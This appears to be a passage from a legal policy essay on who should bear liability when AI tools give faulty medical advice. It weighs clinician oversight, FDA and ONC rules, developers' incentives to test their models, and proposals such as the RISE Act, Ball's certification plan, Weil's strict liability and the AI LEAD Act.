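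Some evidence from real care is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tested whether a computer could tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. It did little better than guessing, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying. But the researchers didn't give the doctors deliberate errors, so the trial can't show how many they would have caught.

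Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, reports that the AI approved 62 percent of requests in Texas and that approvals rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. This shows that reviewers are willing to disagree with the software, though it doesn't prove that the software was wrong. But their task was to review its decisions, while a doctor treating a patient in a clinic may check the software only in passing.

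### When a doctor's check makes the advice worse

A doctor who distrusts a model may reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested 50 doctors on diagnostic cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. It also cites research showing that people often override an algorithm even when told it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most.

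Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes 1,000 treatment recommendations and 20 are wrong. Doctors review them and catch 9 of the 20, about the rate at which the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted a wrong rating. That leaves 11 errors. But if the doctors also replace 2 percent of the 980 correct recommendations with something worse, they add about 20 errors, for a total of 31, and patients as a group would have done better without the review. In this example, the review reduces errors only if doctors wrongly reject fewer than about 1 percent of the correct recommendations.

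Counting errors this way treats them all as equally serious. If the 9 that doctors catch include a fatal dose and the 20 they add are mostly unnecessary blood tests, the check is well worth having. Doctors can also examine the patient, which a text-only model cannot do. Still, a law that made doctors liable for every model error they failed to catch would encourage them to reject more of the model's advice, including good advice.

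Malpractice law already pushes in this direction. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen explained in a 2019 article that a doctor who follows the usual standard of care is fairly safe, but one who departs from it on an AI's advice risks liability if the patient is harmed. The safest course is therefore to use the AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. They also argued that the standard may change as the tools improve, so that a doctor who fails to consult one could be liable. Doctors might then be sued for ignoring a model as well as for trusting it, and they would need better information about its failures than they usually have now.

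### What patients do with a chatbot's advice

Patients who use a chatbot on their own are less able to judge its answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or waiting for an appointment. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models and told the rest to use whatever they normally would.

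| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than those without one. Some left out important details when describing the problem, and some did not use a correct suggestion from the model. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 percent is far too large to be explained by the models' medical knowledge. A developer that tests its model only on complete, well-written case descriptions will overestimate how well it serves patients. Under *Borel*, a court could treat developers as knowing this published result.

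People act on chatbots' advice. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information. Almost a third of those users, or about 7 percent of everyone surveyed, said they had changed their medications because of what it told them. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly said that the Covid drug Paxlovid does not interact with verapamil, a heart drug. One of Paxlovid's ingredients slows the breakdown of verapamil, so the patient's blood pressure can fall dangerously low. In another experiment, people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and trusted both about equally.

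The suit over Bowen Wan's death belongs in this third setting. OpenAI could argue that anyone who takes a prescription drug has a doctor to ask, and that doctors already know the risk because lamotrigine's label warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. But a doctor could not learn from the label that a patient was following a chatbot's schedule, and could hardly correct that advice without hearing about it.

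### Should doctors ask about chatbots?

Etkin and Joralemon think doctors may soon have a duty to find out whether their patients have used AI for medical advice. They suggest asking, "have you used an AI chatbot for advice about your medications or symptoms?" Doctors would then evaluate any advice the chatbot gave and record why they accepted or rejected it.

American hospitals must already ask patients about everything they take, including vitamins and herbal remedies. That question covers a drug started on a chatbot's advice, but it may miss a drug the patient is considering, a prescription the patient has quietly stopped, or a diagnosis from a chatbot. Few patients are likely to volunteer these. In studies of herbal and similar remedies, patients told their doctors about them only around a third of the time, and those who didn't often said nobody had asked. In a survey of nearly 1,700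 American doctors, 29 percent said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

Asking patients about chatbots is good practice because it takes a few seconds and could save someone who is halfway through a dangerous medication taper. But it isn't yet clearly a legal duty. A malpractice court considers what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done, and a doctor can answer that few colleagues ask about chatbots. This defense would weaken if professional bodies started recommending that doctors ask.

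A duty to ask would also let developers shift some of the blame to doctors. If a patient is injured after a chatbot's bad advice, the developer could argue that the doctor should have asked about it and should pay part of the damages. That might be fair if the patient was sitting in the doctor's office with new seizures, but much less so if the patient saw a neurologist in January and ChatGPT wrote the schedule in March. The doctor also knows only what the patient reports, whereas the developer of a hosted chatbot may have every message.

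### The FDA's exemption for software that doctors can check

American regulators also rely on doctors to check software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the FDA does not regulate it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

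1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

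Software that rates mammograms fails the first test, so it remains a device. A tool that uses published guidelines to suggest tapering schedules to neurologists might pass all four.

The FDA published this guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a revised version on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but companies rely on it to decide whether they need FDA clearance. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. One of its examples is a tool that drafts a treatment plan, possibly including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. A professional then revises and finalizes the plan.

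The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's information. The agency excludes software for urgent decisions because a professional would not have time to check. It also warns of automation bias, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

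These recommendations are sensible, but the legal test depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, not on how often doctors catch mistakes. In the study of blood disorders, doctors could read the model's reasoning and still did not recover from its biased answers. A general-purpose model is even harder to review because the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached the answer. The FDA says some developers may need to test how people use their software, and the reliance studies suggest that most should.

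The FDA's commissioner presented the January changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The agency did not ask for public comments beforehand, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

Software that gives recommendations to patients falls outside the exclusion and meets the definition of a device. Yet the law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from fdas revised clinical decision support cds software guidance* (2026), notes that the guidance still focuses only on tools for professionals. For patients' software, the FDA refers to its other policies, under which it leaves some low-risk products alone. A product is also a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care may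 therefore help keep the chatbot outside the FDA's authority, even though patients use it as one.

An exemption from FDA oversight doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits. A jury could accept that a tool met all four criteria for the exemption and still find that its developer knew of a dangerous error and told no one.

### The end of the federal model card for clinical software

Since January 2025, another federal rule has given hospitals some of the information they need to check AI tools. It applies to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. If the software offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, the software's developer has to show users 31 facts about the tool.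 These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, its known risks, how well it works, and how the developer will monitor it. People in the industry call this list a model card.

That requirement is about to end. ONC originally proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to remove the model card from one of those it kept. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), drops only 14 criteria but still removes the model card. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers will no longer have to keep the model card's information up to date or show certifiers how they manage the tools' risks.

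ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards but reports that most public comments opposed removing them. Some commenters said the people who actually read the cards were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

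The commenters have the better argument. We don't expect a doctor to look up a tool's test results while a patient waits. A hospital committee can read the card once and decide which patients the tool suits, and all the hospital's doctors benefit. The FDA is also a poor substitute when a tool falls outside its definition of a device.

The loss is smaller for general-purpose models. The requirement covers predictive tools in certified record systems, so doctors never received information under it about chatbots they opened outside those systems.

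### Contracts that move the risk

Hospitals can still demand the same information when they buy a tool. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 facts in the purchase agreement and asking for them again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Those terms may also decide who pays for an injury. Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in hospital software contracts in a 2009 article. Under these clauses, the hospital agrees not to hold the seller responsible for harm to patients, even when a software fault causes it. Sellers justified this by calling doctors learned intermediaries who should notice the fault.

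A contract like that does not bind the patient, who never signed it. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product claim for personal injury. But the contract can require the hospital to reimburse the developer. If a jury orders the developer to pay $2 million for a dangerous tapering schedule and the hospital has to reimburse it, the developer loses much of its financial reason to fix the model. The cost then falls on the hospital, which can't retrain the model.

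Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who study health law and AI at Stanford, urged hospitals in 2024 to bargain over these terms and to judge each tool's risk separately, considering how likely it is to make errors and how likely staff are to catch them. Under a reasonable contract, the hospital would pay for harm from its own decisions, such as using a tool on children after the developer said it had tested it only on adults. The developer would pay for harm from defects in the model and from dangers it knew about and did not disclose.

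Hospitals can also do things that no individual doctor can, such as test a tool on their own patients' records, give doctors time to check its suggestions, and track how often staff override it. A neurologist who corrects one bad tapering schedule may see it as an isolated mistake, but a hospital that sees its neurologists have corrected 30 can warn the rest of its staff and the developer. *Beyond Automation* (2026) makes the general point that proper oversight may depend on organizational arrangements beyond a clinician's control, which is a good reason not to place the whole burden on the doctor.

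### The RISE Act

A bill in Congress would put much more of the burden on professionals. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate on June 12, 2025. It has nothing to do with New York's RAISE Act. It would protect a developer from civil liability for a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to:

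- publish a model card before release that covers the model's training data, testing, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards;
- publish the model's specification, which includes its standing instructions and the guidance given to people who rated its answers in training, with deletions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations and failures, and of the uses it suits;
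- update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure.

A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose its protection only if the delay caused a later injury. The bill does not protect recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It also does not apply when people use a chatbot without a professional, so it would not affect the suit over Wan's death.

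Senator Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. Her bill would remove a developer's legal reason to keep embarrassing test results out of its model card, because publishing them would give it legal protection. A patient's doctor would then learn more about the model.

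But the bill could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test its model's advice on a rare combination of drugs. It has published every required document, but none mentions the danger because the developer never found it. A doctor follows the advice of the model, which has been reliable for years, and the patient has a stroke. The developer was careless but not reckless, so it is immune. If the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would, the malpractice claim fails too. Under ordinary tort law, the patient could at least argue that the developer should have run the test.

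The required model card may also be too weak to justify immunity. Developers would have to describe their models at least as rigorously as their competitors do, which is a low standard when the industry discloses little about risks, as the 2025 transparency index found. The bill doesn't require an outside check of the card's accuracy. It defines a learned professional as someone who exercises independent judgment, as Qazi's trained doctors were supposed to do, but it doesn't address whether professionals can catch the errors the card describes.

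Courts have been stricter with drug makers whose promotion undercut their warnings, as in *Stevens*. But under the RISE Act, a developer that published an accurate model card and then oversold its model to hospitals might keep its immunity unless a patient could show knowing misrepresentation or recklessness.

Congress has not passed the bill. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in committee in June 2026, six months after the bill was supposed to take effect.

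### When to leave the warning to a clinician

A developer should be able to rely on clinicians to catch a danger if it has described the danger to them and tests show that they catch it when using the model. Before selling a tool to neurologists, for example, the developer could give 50 of them realistic cases in which the tool makes known mistakes. Suppose they correct nearly all the doses that are ten times too high but accept most of the tapering schedules that are slightly too fast. The developer can then rely on neurologists to catch the overdoses, but it should fix the tapering errors, block those answers, or have separate software add a warning each time.

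Diagnostic software with a single purpose will pass such tests most easily, because the developer can cover most of what the tool does. For a general-purpose model, the burden should shift to clinicians one task at a time. A doctor who uses the model for a task its developer has advised against should bear more of the responsibility, provided the developer explained what could go wrong. The developer should remain responsible for dangers it knew about and did not disclose, whatever the doctor used the model for.

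When a patient uses a chatbot alone, the duty to warn should stay with the developer, because it can warn the patient in the conversation and no clinician is there to do so. A doctor who later asks the patient about chatbot use may catch bad advice, but the developer shouldn't rely on this.

Utah is already piloting an AI platform, Doctronic, that can renew prescriptions for drugs on an approved list without a doctor making the decision, according to Etkin and Joralemon. A company whose software takes over the prescriber's decision has no prescriber to pass a warning to, so it should have to give patients the warnings a careful doctor would have given.

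## Does a duty to look for misuse discourage looking?

If a developer is responsible for the dangers it knows about, it has a reason not to find out about them. Adam Raine's parents could count the messages OpenAI had flagged for self-harm only because OpenAI had built software to flag them and kept the results. They also compared GPT-4o's scores in short and long conversations, using figures OpenAI had published.

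The constructive knowledge rule is supposed to keep companies from choosing not to look for misuse, but it works only if a company expects to be held liable for misuse it failed to discover.

### A test that costs less than ignorance

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and can test whether it gives unsafe advice about seizure drugs. The figures here are invented. The test costs $1 million. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has this fault, which would cause $50 million in harm. A warning costs $2 million and would prevent all of that harm.

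| What the developer does | Average cost to everyone | Cost to the developer if only actual knowledge counts | Cost to the developer if it must answer for what a reasonable test would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, and warns if it finds the fault | 1 + (10% × 2) = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Warns without testing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 10% × 50 = 5 | 0 | 5 |

Testing has the lowest total cost to society. If the law holds the developer responsible only for what it actually knows, the developer saves 1.2 by staying ignorant, and patients bear an average loss of 5. If the law also holds it responsible for what a reasonable test would have shown, staying ignorant becomes its most expensive choice, so it runs the test.

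The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general theory in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the results. Under strict liability, a company gathers the right amount of information because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether a court treats the failure to investigate as negligence in itself or asks only whether the company took enough care given what it knew.

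Even the more lenient rule requires an ignorant company to take the care that suits an average risk. In the example, the average harm is 5 and a warning costs 2, so a developer that skipped the test would have to warn anyway, and testing would save it 0.8. But if the chance of the fault is only 3 percent, the average harm falls to 1.5, less than the cost of a warning. The ignorant developer then owes no warning and pays nothing, while testing would cost it 1.06 on average. The test would still leave society better off by 0.44. A general-purpose model has many possible faults that are each unlikely, so under this rule a developer could have good legal reasons to leave most of them unexamined.

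### Why ignorance can still pay

The example also assumes that a developer that skips the test always pays when somebody gets hurt. In practice, the family may never learn that AI was involved, may be unable to prove that it caused the injury, or may face a jury that thinks a reasonable company would have skipped the test. Skipping the test therefore costs the developer, on average, 5 multiplied by its chance of having to pay. If that chance is below 24 percent, skipping the test is cheaper than running it.

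Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that the law gave chemical manufacturers an incentive not to research whether their products were toxic. A person who gets cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce research showing that the chemical can cause such a disease. Usually only the manufacturer can do that research, so it can generally avoid liability by doing none. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for over 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce.

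A manufacturer that investigates takes a risk. Some courts excuse a company whose testing was state of the art, but if a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses that protection and the plaintiff can use any bad results against it. Regulators may also make a company that reports a danger do more tests or accept limits on sales, but they will probably leave alone a company with nothing to report.

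Wagner criticizes Shavell's conclusion about strict liability because it assumes that injured people have another source of evidence. Even under strict liability, they have to prove that the product hurt them.

Chatbot cases are often easier to prove than chemical cases. If the conversation survives, the family can read the advice and see what happened next. Outsiders can put the same question to the model while the developer still offers it. Wagner limits the argument to harms that take a long time to appear and could have many causes, so it doesn't cover seizures during a 25-day drug taper. A claim that years of using a chatbot had made teenagers more isolated would be much closer to the chemical cases, because the developer holds most of the records a researcher would need. Cases involving open-weight models can also be hard to prove, because there may be no record of the conversation.

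The risk of creating evidence can also push a developer toward vague warnings. In the example, warning everyone costs 0.8 more than testing first. If the developer expects its test results to add more than 0.8 to its legal costs, it will skip the test and warn everyone. This may be one reason chatbots carry general notices that AI can make mistakes, although such notices are also inexpensive and true. The example makes this strategy look better than it is, because it assumes that a warning written without testing works as well as one that names a known fault.

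Insurance can further weaken the incentive to investigate. A company that investigates may discover that it has to pay for expensive precautions, while one that stays ignorant can insure against the harm and avoid that risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may therefore decline information even when it is free. As a remedy, they describe an insurer that charges every customer the same premium and gives a rebate to those that investigate and then take the extra care a dangerous activity needs. An insurer could offer AI developers a similar rebate for testing their models and fixing the problems they find.

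### Unclear tests and imperfect warnings

After a patient has died, a test the developer didn't run seems like an obvious one to have run. The jury hears about one question on one drug, but before release the developer had to choose among thousands of topics to test. If juries blame developers for every missed test, negligence starts to work like strict liability. Ben-Shahar (1997) makes this point in *Causation and Forseeability* about courts that make errors in applying the negligence rule. If juries excuse too many missed tests, developers again benefit from not looking for misuse.

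A published list of expected tests would reduce this uncertainty, but a developer might then test only what is on the list.

Warnings are also less effective in practice than in the example. Suppose that half the harm happens despite the warning. Testing and warning then cost society 3.7 on average, which is less than 5 but much more than before. If the developer could remove the fault by retraining the model for 10, then testing, and retraining if it finds the fault, would cost only 2 on average. But a developer that can end its liability with a warning pays 1.2, so it will warn and leave the fault in place.

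Under product law, a warning does not excuse an avoidable design fault. The remedies below differ partly in whether they keep pressure on the developer to fix such faults.

### Protection for good-faith red-teaming

An outside researcher who tries to get dangerous answers from a chatbot may break its terms of use and lose the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

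It's harder for a developer to benefit from ignorance when other people can find a fault and publish it. Their findings also give injured people some of the evidence that chemical plaintiffs lacked. And the developer has more reason to look, if only to find the problem before an outsider does. But without access to the developer's records, researchers can't study how often real users run into a fault.

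A serious objection is that a person who wants help with a weapon can pretend to be a researcher. In response, companies could register researchers who test for the most dangerous abilities, and protect the testing but not the publication of instructions for causing harm. The proposal also depends on voluntary promises, which a company can interpret narrowly when the results are embarrassing. Wagner (2004) warns that companies with a great deal at stake will spend money to discredit public research.

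Lawmakers could also protect a developer's own red-teaming by preventing plaintiffs from using the results in court. This would remove the penalty for knowing about misuse and make engineers more willing to write down what they find. On its own, however, it would serve the public poorly, because a developer could test its model, discover the unsafe schedules and tell nobody, and courts would treat it as though it had never looked. A broad privilege might also hide records like Lederle's letter to the FDA in *Feldman*.

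A better rule would protect test results only if the developer promptly fixed the problem or warned the people at risk. Alternatively, if a developer completed an agreed set of tests, lawmakers could bar claims that it should have tested more, while leaving it liable for ignoring the results. California's confidentiality rule for incident reports gives developers much less protection, because a plaintiff can still demand the same information from them.

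### Ball's exchange of immunity for certification

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposes replacing many lawsuits over misuse with private inspection. Under his plan, set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

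The developer would remain liable under consumer protection and other statutes, and for harm from its own use of a model. If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke the body's license, and every developer the body had certified would lose its immunity. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient inspector.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because the network has too many uses for its owner to answer for them all. Ball thinks foreseeability offers little protection to a company selling something as general as intelligence, since almost any human act becomes a foreseeable use. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85 percent under the federal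 program for vaccine injuries.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue more broadly, on grounds of cost, that product liability is often unjustified where market forces and regulation are fairly strong. Chatbots don't easily meet that condition, because the new state laws on AI mostly leave ordinary injuries to the courts.

The telephone comparison fits some kinds of misuse better than others. A developer whose model translates a fraudulent letter for a criminal is somewhat like a phone company. But when a patient asks how to come off a drug, the model writes the advice itself, which a phone company doesn't do. It is also unclear whether the patient has misused the model. The developer would argue that using a chatbot in place of a doctor was misuse, so cases like the Wan family's could depend on how the statute defines the word.

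Ball's plan would give developers a strong incentive to look for whatever their private inspector requires. Ball wants governance to encourage usage monitoring and public information about a model's risks, so an inspector might well require both. Developers would also have less reason to hide bad results from an auditor than from a plaintiff's lawyer. But a certified developer might not be liable for failing to find a danger outside the required tests. Looking could even leave it worse off, because a developer that finds a danger and does too little about it may be reckless and lose its immunity, while one that never looked may have been only careless.

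The hardest question for the plan is why an injured bystander should bear the loss. Ball suggested in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that AI companies and their customers could divide the risks by contract. A reader replied that a bystander has no contract with the developer and is much less able to make the product safer. Ball's certification plan does not rely on such contracts, but its immunity still leaves the bystander with the loss when a certified developer was only negligent.

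Ball mentions a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but a plaintiff could prove otherwise. Developers would then still face some legal risk if they remained ignorant of misuse. Ball thinks this version might also discourage some companies from joining.

The plan draws on an earlier proposal for competing private regulators by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would itself be eligible for certification. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar California bill, SB 813, in 2025, and Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, supported it. Like the RISE Act, these proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for better safety practices, but they add an outside check on developers.

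### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting with explosives. A developer would then be liable for the resulting harm even if it had been careful. Weil also favors compulsory liability insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes.

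In principle, strict liability creates the strongest incentive to look for misuse. Nobody has to decide what a reasonable test was, because the developer pays whether or not it ran one. Strict liability also keeps the incentive to fix the model. When warnings prevent only half the harm, the developer pays 3.7 on average if it tests and warns, but 2 if it tests and retrains.

Strict liability would have a mixed effect on disclosure. A developer would want to warn users whenever a warning reduced the harm it had to pay for, but it would have no similar reason to publish evidence that helped injured people trace their injuries to its model. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes how companies, particularly in biomedicine, have delayed or reduced liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs need, and strict liability does nothing to prevent this.

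Its opponents worry that developers would have to pay for harm they could not have prevented. Ben-Shahar explains that such liability can lead a company to stop making something worthwhile, just as a carmaker might produce fewer cars if it had to pay for accidents caused by bad roads. It doesn't necessarily make the company take too much care, since extra care would not reduce what it owes. The danger is greatest for open weights, because the developer would pay for harm done with copies it can neither monitor nor repair. Weil could reply that those who carry out an activity should pay for the harm it causes. That is a good principle, but a developer that gives a model away would pay for all of the harm while receiving few of the benefits.

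In Hyperdimensional, Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. Weil's proposed punitive damages would partly address this by making a company pay for taking a catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

Other scholars who want tort law to govern AI, such as Abungu and Herbosch, are more cautious and would work within negligence law. In the chatbot cases so far, judges have considered negligence and ordinary product liability, not a special rule for abnormally dangerous activities.

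### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers, on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue.

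In a failure-to-warn case, the bill would give developers roughly the incentive in the last column of the table, because they would be liable for dangers they should have known about. OpenAI could no longer defeat such a federal claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. Losing that defense would make a developer that didn't know of a danger more likely to have to pay. The increase matters most where the chance of paying is now close to 24 percent, the point at which testing becomes worthwhile.

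The bill would strengthen the incentive to warn users, but honest test results could still become evidence against the developer. The bill also would not specify which tests are enough. Ball's main complaint about negligence law is that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the standards after an accident, and this complaint applies to the bill too. Under Ball's plan, specialists would write the standards in advance, but injured people could lose their claims over dangers the specialists had missed.

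Congress could combine the two approaches by passing the liability bill and letting a developer show a jury a good independent audit as evidence of care. A patient could still argue that the auditors should have asked about seizure drugs.
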